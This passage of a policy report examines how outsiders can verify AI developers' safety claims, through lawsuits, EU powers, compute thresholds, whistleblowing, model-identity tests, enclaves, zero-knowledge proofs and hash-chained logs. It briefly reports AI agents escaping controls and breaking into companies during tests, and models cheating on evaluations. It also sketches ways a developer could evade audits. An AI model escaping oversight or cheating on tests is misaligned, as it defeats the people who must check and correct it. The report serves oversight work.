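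States can also use ordinary consumer protection law, which applies however much computing power a developer used. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, they also allege that the company misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing and weakened safeguards to raise revenue.

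The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that one demand would stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court would probably struggle to judge whether OpenAI had met that condition.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that "no system is perfect" and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI also wants to work with states on "realistic" policies. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the cases go ahead, the states could obtain internal test results, question staff under oath, and compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. But this usually takes years, and the model in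 question may no longer be in use by then.

Investors have some legal protection against false claims too. In the October filing for its share listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates, but still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a reasonable basis for trusting the company's word, but it doesn't let outsiders verify the claim.

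### What the EU can do

The AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models escalate, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and any other information needed to show that a developer complies. If this information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. It can then order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

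The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Ignoring a request or sending a misleading answer is enough for a fine, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (general-purpose models) |
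|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check on the developer | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Evaluation by the AI Office |
| What officials can see | Published documents, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Any information needed to show compliance |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
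| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

These powers could help the Office check all four parts of the filter claim. It could ask for traffic counts to check coverage, and for deployment records to see whether the tested model is the one in use. It could estimate the miss rate by sending its own test requests. It could also ask for a list of every deployment with its filter setting. That list would include only deployments the company knew about, but the threat of a fine for a misleading answer would give the company a strong reason to look for others.

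The Office's right to enter a building is more limited. According to Mondaq, it can interview people and inspect premises only when investigating certain AI *systems*, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model. A filter is often part of the product rather than the model, so the Office might be able to inspect one this way.

The Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests.

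The Office does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a model developer yet. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its advisers include 60 independent experts appointed in June.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the Office to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, because a thorough evaluation of one of these companies would be more useful than letters to 30 companies. It would also show whether the Office has the staff and equipment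 to use Article 92.

### Three proposals in Congress

None of the main federal proposals has become law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July 2026. It would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license independent private organisations to assess developers' practices and how they respond to risks, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

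Licensing would fill the main gap in the Illinois law, but the July proposal could also have replaced that law. Trahan's office said the proposal would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in force.

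According to Transformer, the other two proposals give the government a more direct role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company couldn't choose or dismiss those evaluators, which would remove the main weakness of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with METR and others. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

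### Do the laws cover the right models?

SB 53 and SB 315 define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, in a statement described by the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

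A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below SB 53's threshold for a "frontier model", or cover that model in its framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply either, because it concerns only risk from frontier models. If one of a company's most capable models falls below the threshold, the company could make a false claim about the model's biology filter without breaking this part of SB 53, though consumer law might still apply.

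Lawmakers chose this measure when adding computing power to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, seemed the main way to make models more capable. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The state laws count computing used for later training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computing a model uses to answer.

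*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. This shows how badly a pretraining measure can rank finished models, although the figures are for loss rather than computing power.

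Outsiders can't easily check a developer's computing figure. Estimating it means multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of top speed they reached in practice. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 50 days at 30% of top speed, and about 1.1 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The state laws would apply only in the second case. An outsider might learn roughly how many chips a company used, but would have to guess the percentage. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, and that developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

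An auditor with training logs and chip records could check much more accurately whether a model crosses the computing threshold, but Illinois requires audits only of companies that already count as frontier developers. A company that keeps every model just under the threshold, or miscounts, never has to hire an auditor who might catch the error. The definition is also ambiguous because it doesn't mention computing used to generate training data with another model.

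By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which models and companies it covers.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more of today's leading models, but better training methods could eventually bring dangerous models below it too. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and embedded outside auditors. Capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, but a developer that runs its own tests could underestimate its model, deliberately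 or not.

A rule covering every general-purpose model from companies above a certain revenue would be easier to verify, because financial auditors already check revenue. The rule could also set a low computing threshold to exclude trivial models. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model, a problem that California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 and left for later laws.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

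Employees can reveal things an auditor didn't know to ask about. SB 53 and SB 315 bar frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. In California, an employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

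The protection applies only to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the contractor platform may not qualify. The laws protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and Illinois also protects reports to the state emergency agency. Neither law protects reports to an outside auditor, even the one that Illinois requires the company to hire. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Extending the protection to reports made to auditors would be a simple and valuable change.

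Unlike the rest of SB 53, California's whistleblower rules cover danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. They would protect an employee who reported that a missing filter created a catastrophic risk, even on a model that the disclosure rules don't cover.

The EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting channel open to AI developers' contractors as well as their staff. People can submit evidence through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The channel is well suited to checking the filter claim, because anyone working on Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms might have noticed a dangerous answer. A separate channel lets companies that build products on a model complain about its developer.

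Incident reports provide evidence after something has gone wrong. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports.

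Reports from outsiders matter because a victim may notice an attack before the developer admits to it. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. OpenAI also said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

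McCandlish argues that the 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Even with a lower threshold, OpenAI might not have had to report it. Most categories in the state definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped their controls during a test, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to bring out such behaviour.

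Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic would almost certainly not have qualified as a reportable incident, because nobody has linked it to any harm. Yet it is the best evidence so far that a developer can be wrong about where its filter runs. States could collect more such evidence by requiring developers to report serious safeguard failures even when nobody gets hurt.

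## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove a claim without revealing the model?

An auditor or regulator can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether users get the same model. The developer could let them check by sharing the weights and giving them access to its servers, but that would risk leaking a valuable trade secret. Cryptography and secure hardware offer ways to check that the two models match while keeping the weights private.

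### Committing to a model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single weight produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of version 4.1's weights without revealing the weights. If it later shows an auditor a file it says is version 4.1, the auditor can hash the file and compare the result with the published one. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, because the developer can no longer substitute another file without the auditor noticing.

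An auditor can also commit to a private test set by publishing its hash before testing, and can later prove that nobody swapped in easier questions. Hashing alone doesn't hide a short statement. If a developer commits to a pass mark of "1%", anyone can hash a few likely pass marks and see which one matches, so the developer should add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

A cryptographic commitment binds a company to particular weights, "not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*). It doesn't show which file the company's servers are running. Because any change to the weights produces an unrelated hash, comparing hashes also can't show whether the change was trivial or a complete replacement.

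### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders who can't see the servers can still test a model by comparing answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two services and tested whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their best test typically caught a quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time. They also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because a watermark or a badly implemented setting can also cause one.

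Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that such tests are easy to defeat. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. The test from Gao and colleagues lost nearly all its power when a quantized model answered only a fifth of the requests. An auditor can do much better by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and the auditor needs a copy of the model to compare against.

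The best evidence of actual substitution concerns unofficial resellers, which sell access to leading models in countries where the developers don't. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran an identity test on 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service but about 37% through the resellers. None of this suggests that developers swap models on their own services.

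The newest test, which Miao, Huang and colleagues describe in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), is much cheaper and seems more accurate. It relies on the fact that each model, when asked to pick a random number from a list, picks certain numbers more often than others. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They score each question with a standard statistical test, then combine the five scores so that a strong result on one question can decide the outcome.

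They tried this on 16 current models, with each model posing as each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But none of the 240 pairs matched a model with its own quantized copy, a substitution that Cai and colleagues had found hard to detect. The test is also sensitive to harmless changes. When Miao and colleagues made large changes to the instructions given to GPT-6 Sol, the test flagged it as a different model every time. At the usual 5% significance level, an honest service checked daily would fail about 18 times a year by chance, so an auditor should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

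A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, but someone checking the developer has no such reference. An auditor with inside access can create one by recording answers from the model under audit, using the same settings as the public service, and later comparing them with answers from an ordinary account. This costs almost nothing and should catch most cases where the developer serves a different model by mistake. A dishonest developer could still pass the test by recognising the questions and sending only those to the audited model.

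### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it or alter the program inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed and built a system for auditing a model inside an enclave.

The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, and creates a new encryption key. The hardware then signs a statement containing a hash of the image and the key. The developer and the auditor each check this statement to confirm that a real enclave is running the expected software. The developer uses the key to encrypt the model's weights, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test code and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.

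Once the enclave has the weights, the code and the questions, it hashes each of them. It then runs the test in an isolated area, so that faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the rest of the process, and produces one overall score. The hardware signs a second attestation, which links the score to the three hashes and goes into a public log.

To serve the model to users, the developer loads it into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement showing that the audited model produced it.

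The developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse a private test set without the developer's staff saving a copy. The auditor never sees the weights, and the public sees the hashes and the score. But the auditor also gets only the score, so it could not detect cheating as Britain's AI Security Institute has, by reading what models did during its tests. The test code could send the auditor a random sample of answers, if the developer agreed.

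An enclave can also show how two versions of a model are related. In the prototype, it can quantize a model and sign a statement that the smaller version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same method could cover further training. That could link the public model to the refusal-free variants that evaluators often test.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on an ordinary processor at Amazon.

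| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip (GPU), no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using a CPU, since the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with a CPU that has no enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubles the cost. Newer GPUs also have enclaves. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of similar size in one, output speed fell by 15% when the model handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at a time.

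A commercial service could easily tolerate a 3% overhead. But the largest models need many chips working together, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not yet span several chips. In March 2026, Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, still described enclave support as inconsistent across different kinds of AI chip.

### The filter claim in an enclave

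Schnabl and colleagues attested a model, but the same steps would also work for a filter. Suppose a developer puts its biology filter and version 4.1 of its model in one enclave. A short program sends every request to the filter and passes it to the model only if the filter's risk score is 50 or less. The attestation includes hashes of the program, the filter, the model and the settings.

An auditor who has read the program can then be confident that every answer with a valid attestation passed through that filter and came from that model. This establishes two parts of the claim, coverage and model identity, for that one deployment. If an engineer raised the cut-off from 50 to 70, the hash of the settings would change, and anyone checking the attestations would notice.

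Attestation helps less with the miss rate. It can prove that the filter missed two requests out of 500 in a particular test, but not that the test was any good. A filter that blocks only messages containing the word "anthrax" would get a perfect, properly attested score on 500 requests that all contain that word.

Each update to the filter also produces a new hash, so the old score no longer applies. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its filters every 24 hours, so it would need a new attested test every day. At the prototype's speed, 300 answers of 200 tokens each would take about nine hours and cost $3.50. To support a claim that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, the developer would need 300,000 trials, which would take about a year on the prototype but less than four days at the GPU's speed.

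Attestation can't prove that no other deployment exists, because it covers only what runs inside the enclave. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms would have produced no attestation, and nobody looking at the public product would have known that one was missing. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only enclaves running the filter can decrypt them, but the developer trained the model and might have kept an unencrypted copy.

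Attestation might still have exposed the contractor problem if the contractors' software had rejected any answer that came without a valid statement about the filter. The platforms would have stopped working on the first day, and an engineer would probably have found the wrong setting within hours. Developers could use attestation this way to catch their own mistakes, even if no outsider checked.

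### Whom the checker still has to trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation trusts the hardware company to have designed the enclave well, kept its signing key secret and signed only true statements. In the prototype, that company is Amazon, which also develops AI models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that each reader can rely on a company they trust. But then a flaw in any of the enclaves could leak the weights or the test questions.

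The hardware must also be physically secure. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to protect against someone with access to the machine, while Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on the enclave itself. Researchers have found serious flaws in enclaves. A developer that hosts its own hardware would have unlimited unsupervised access to it, so an auditor who suspects deliberate cheating would want the machines kept on someone else's premises, or at least sealed.

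Cai and colleagues think the main barrier is that companies have to adopt the technology and offer attestations to their users. Companies would also have to publish the software inside the enclave, or let someone trustworthy read it, because otherwise the hash only proves that some unknown program ran.

### Proving the calculation itself

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. They let a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For a model, the statement might be that the weights matching a published hash produce a particular answer to a particular request.

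The developer writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and encodes the numbers in them as polynomials. If a step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so the checker only needs to compare them at one random point. If *d* is a million and the checker picks from about 2²⁵⁴ points, as in one common system, a false proof has practically no chance of passing. The developer adds random numbers to hide the weights. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds for one 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

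Two papers from 2024 applied this to audits. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, by Tobin South and colleagues, presents a way for a developer to prove that a model with secret weights earned a stated score on a test. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and can then answer an auditor's questions about either with more proofs. Both teams worked with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

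Producing the proof takes the most computation. An early system needed about an hour to produce one for GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019, according to *NanoZK* (2026). The computation required has since fallen a great deal. Most of the figures in this table come from *Sable* (2026), which compares several recent systems.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Covers the whole calculation | Hides the weights |
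|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | About 0.4 seconds per token | Yes | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | About 0.02 seconds per token | Yes | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token | About 0.06 seconds per token for every 100 billion parameters in use | Yes | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 21 minutes for at most eight tokens | No, 5 of 163 pieces | No |

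The systems ran on different hardware, so the comparison is rough. FlashProve is the most impressive because it handles a large model with full secrecy. At its rate, proving 300 test requests of 1,024 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would take about five hours on one GPU. A developer could easily spend that much GPU time on an audit.

Using zero-knowledge proofs for every answer in a public service would be slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that only two published systems reported how much slower they were than running the model normally, and the slowdown ranged from 24 to about 1,000 times. For now, attestation is much more practical for everyday traffic, while zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional tests in which the two sides can't agree on any hardware to trust.

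The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the one users get. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so developers have to convert the model to whole numbers first. When Lim and Yong did this to a small Llama-style model, the converted version chose the same next token as the original only about 85% of the time. Either the auditor needs separate evidence that the converted model is as safe as the original, or the developer has to serve the converted model to all users.

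Lim and Yong reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the calculation. The developer commits to the numbers passing between all 163 pieces of the model before learning which pieces it must prove. Otherwise, it could falsify a piece that won't be checked. Lim and Yong proved the first and last pieces and three others chosen at random, so a single false piece in the middle had a 1.9% chance of being checked. It would take 160 independent checks to reach a 95% chance of catching a fault that recurred in the same place. This might deter a company that cheats constantly, but it gives little assurance about any one answer.

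*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts the time to commit to a calculation down to 6 milliseconds by replacing cryptographic assumptions with "separability assumptions". Its guarantee therefore depends on how well those assumptions hold for the model in question.

Proving that a calculation was done correctly does not make the test set more realistic or reveal a deployment that the developer left out. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore do no better than attestation on those parts of the filter claim.

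### Proofs about training

Some safety claims are about how a model was trained. A developer might say that it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, or that nobody trained the model further after an audit.

Jin and colleagues built a system for checking a related claim. A customer pays a company to fine-tune a model on the customer's data, but the company won't reveal the weights. The company publishes a hash of the starting model, and the customer hashes the data. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, it stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer.

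After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave reruns them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Each block starts from numbers that its neighbours produced, so the blocks form a chain back to the published starting model and the customer's data. The enclave handles only one block at a time, so it doesn't need room for the whole model.

Recording all this made training 11–36% slower on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and took at least 130 gigabytes of storage for just 2,048 training examples. The chance of catching a dishonest company depended heavily on how it cheated.

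| What the company did | Blocks the customer checked | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Tampered with 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| The same | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model with blocks of four layers and eight steps. Random checks are very good at catching a company that does less work than it charged for, but much worse at catching a small, deliberate change to the weights, which could matter more for safety. A customer worried about that kind of change can check every block, though this takes much more computation.

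The same approach could support a claim about training data. The developer would commit to the full dataset, and the chain would connect it to the hash of the finished model. An auditor's software, running inside an enclave, could then search the data for dangerous biology papers. If the chain began with random weights and the auditor checked every block, the developer could not have hidden any extra training. The auditor would still depend on the software to recognise a dangerous paper.

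None of these studies has done this for a frontier model's full training, and zero-knowledge proofs are even further from doing so. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists a system called VeriLoRA that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

### Accounting for computing power

A proof about one model's training doesn't rule out another model that the developer never mentioned. An auditor can look for one by adding up the working time of all the developer's chips and subtracting the time its declared training runs and services used.

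The record of chip use has to be nearly complete to be useful. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and can explain 90% of their time over 90 days. At 40% of top speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the unexplained time. That is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws but above the 10²⁵ that Anthropic has proposed. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the auditor would have to account for all but about 3% of the chips' time.

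A developer could also hide a secret run by exaggerating how much computing a declared one needed. Rerunning random blocks of the declared run, as Jin and colleagues do, would help expose this because the auditor could measure how much work each block takes. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't help by itself because, as Lim and Yong point out, even proving every piece of a calculation doesn't establish how much physical computing took place.

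The auditor also needs a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents, and usage records that the company can't alter. Chips that securely record their own work would make this far easier, but such hardware checks, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-4, are not ready yet.

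## How is auditability built into an AI system?

Building auditability into an AI system means designing it to keep records as it runs, and to let outsiders test it, before anyone knows which claims they will want to check. For example, an auditor can count the requests that bypassed a filter only if something recorded each request as it arrived.

The idea comes partly from aviation. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, an Oxford computer scientist, proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why the robot had caused an accident. A developer can do much the same for a language model by recording the requests it receives, its answers and the decisions of the software around it.

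Developers have to choose most of these features early, because nobody can log last month's traffic today.

| Feature | What it records or exposes | When to decide | What someone can later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | The data, code, settings and starting model of each run | Before the run | What the developer trained on; how two versions are related |
| Saved checkpoints | Copies of the model from several points in training | Before deleting them | What a stage of training changed |
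| Activity logs | Requests, tool calls, filter decisions, human overrides | Before deployment | Whether the filter checked every request; who approved an action |
| Tamper-evident storage | Later changes to the log | Before the first entry | Whether anyone has rewritten the log |
| Separate switches | The system with one safeguard off | When designing the software | How much each safeguard contributes |
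| Auditor interface | Current settings, logs and test versions | Preferably before deployment | Whether anything has changed since the audit |
| Readable reasoning | The steps a model writes before it answers | Before training | Some kinds of misbehaviour |

### Training records and checkpoints

A developer can give every training run an identifier and store with it the exact versions of the data, code and settings used. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU AI Act, recommends this so that engineers can trace a model's unwanted behaviour back to its training data and reconstruct how they made the model.

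An auditor can also use these records to trace how one model was made from another. Suppose the public model, version 4.1, came out of run 212, and the refusal-free variant that evaluators tested came from 4.1 plus a short run 219. The auditor can then see that the tested model differs from the public one only by run 219. Without the record of that run, the auditor has only the developer's word that the two are closely related.

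With a searchable record of what each training run rewarded, Anthropic might also not have had to correct what it told METR about the training of Claude Opus 4's reasoning.

Checkpoints let an auditor compare a model before and after a stage of training, for example to see whether refusal training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to decline. If the developer has deleted the earlier checkpoint, it may have to repeat an expensive training run to make this comparison. But a checkpoint from before refusal training is attractive to thieves, so it needs security at least as strong as the released model's.

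### What goes into the log

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an activity log should include all of an agent's inputs and outputs, stored separately for each component, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the identity of the model. Separate entries are especially useful for checking the filter claim because, when a user gets a refusal, only they can show whether the filter blocked the request or the model declined it.

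Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a more structured log for agents that use tools. Each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- which guardrails checked it, their verdicts and the policy version
- any human approval, including who gave it and what they saw
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents the agent had read, and whether it was working in a test or a live system
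- the versions of the software involved
- which other agent, if any, delegated the task

Recording the proposed action separately from the one that ran helps investigators locate a fault when the two differ. If an agent proposed deleting a test database but the command ran on the live one, investigators can see that the fault arose between the proposal and its execution.

Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched simulated logs for guardrail decisions, every result of a structured query was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 results of an ordinary text search.

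A log of human overrides should record what the reviewer saw as well as the approval. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, or from people not actually exercising oversight, and that ordinary system logs do not capture these problems. If a log shows that one employee approved 400 overrides in an hour after seeing a one-line summary of each, an auditor can reasonably doubt that anyone reviewed them.

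The developer also has to decide how long to keep its records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests storing complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation requires it or the use is especially risky. Anthropic was able to search its contractors' old conversations for dangerous requests only because it still had them. If it had deleted conversations after 30 days, it could have searched only about one of the eleven months when the filters were off. Users lose some privacy when their conversations are kept for a long time, however, so the developer should encrypt the text and limit who can read it.

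### Hash chaining in three entries

A developer that controls its own logs could rewrite them after an incident. Hash chaining makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each entry. The hashes in this example are four made-up characters each, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 7001, risk score 12, allowed | 0000 | 4e1b |
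| 2 | Request 7002, risk score 91, allowed by staff override | 4e1b | c72a |
| 3 | Request 7003, risk score 8, allowed | c72a | 19d5 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "risk score 19, allowed" to hide the override. The new entry 2 has a different hash, say 8f03. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c72a, so anyone who checks the chain sees that the hashes don't match.

The forger can fix this by putting 8f03 into entry 3, which changes entry 3's own hash to, say, 6ab0. The chain is consistent again, and an auditor who sees only the log can't detect the forgery. But if the developer had sent the auditor entry 3's original hash, 19d5, when it wrote the entry, the auditor would notice that the log now ends in 6ab0.

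*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genetic sequences. The paper acknowledges that the system's log and the software that checks it are under the same control, so an administrator could rewrite the log's hash chain or cut off its end. For example, deleting the last entry of a three-entry chain leaves a valid chain of two. To detect such changes, an outsider needs to hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

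Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of a batch of entries into one short value and publish it on a public blockchain. With batches of 100, someone can prove that a particular entry belongs to the batch by supplying about seven other hashes, without revealing the other 99 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. A developer that already has an auditor could send the auditor the latest hash every hour. The developer could still alter entries made since the last hash, but sending hashes more often would leave less time to do so.

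Logging adds little processing or storage. At the rates Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, logging each of Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges as one entry would have taken under two hours of processing and about 68 gigabytes of storage over the eleven months.

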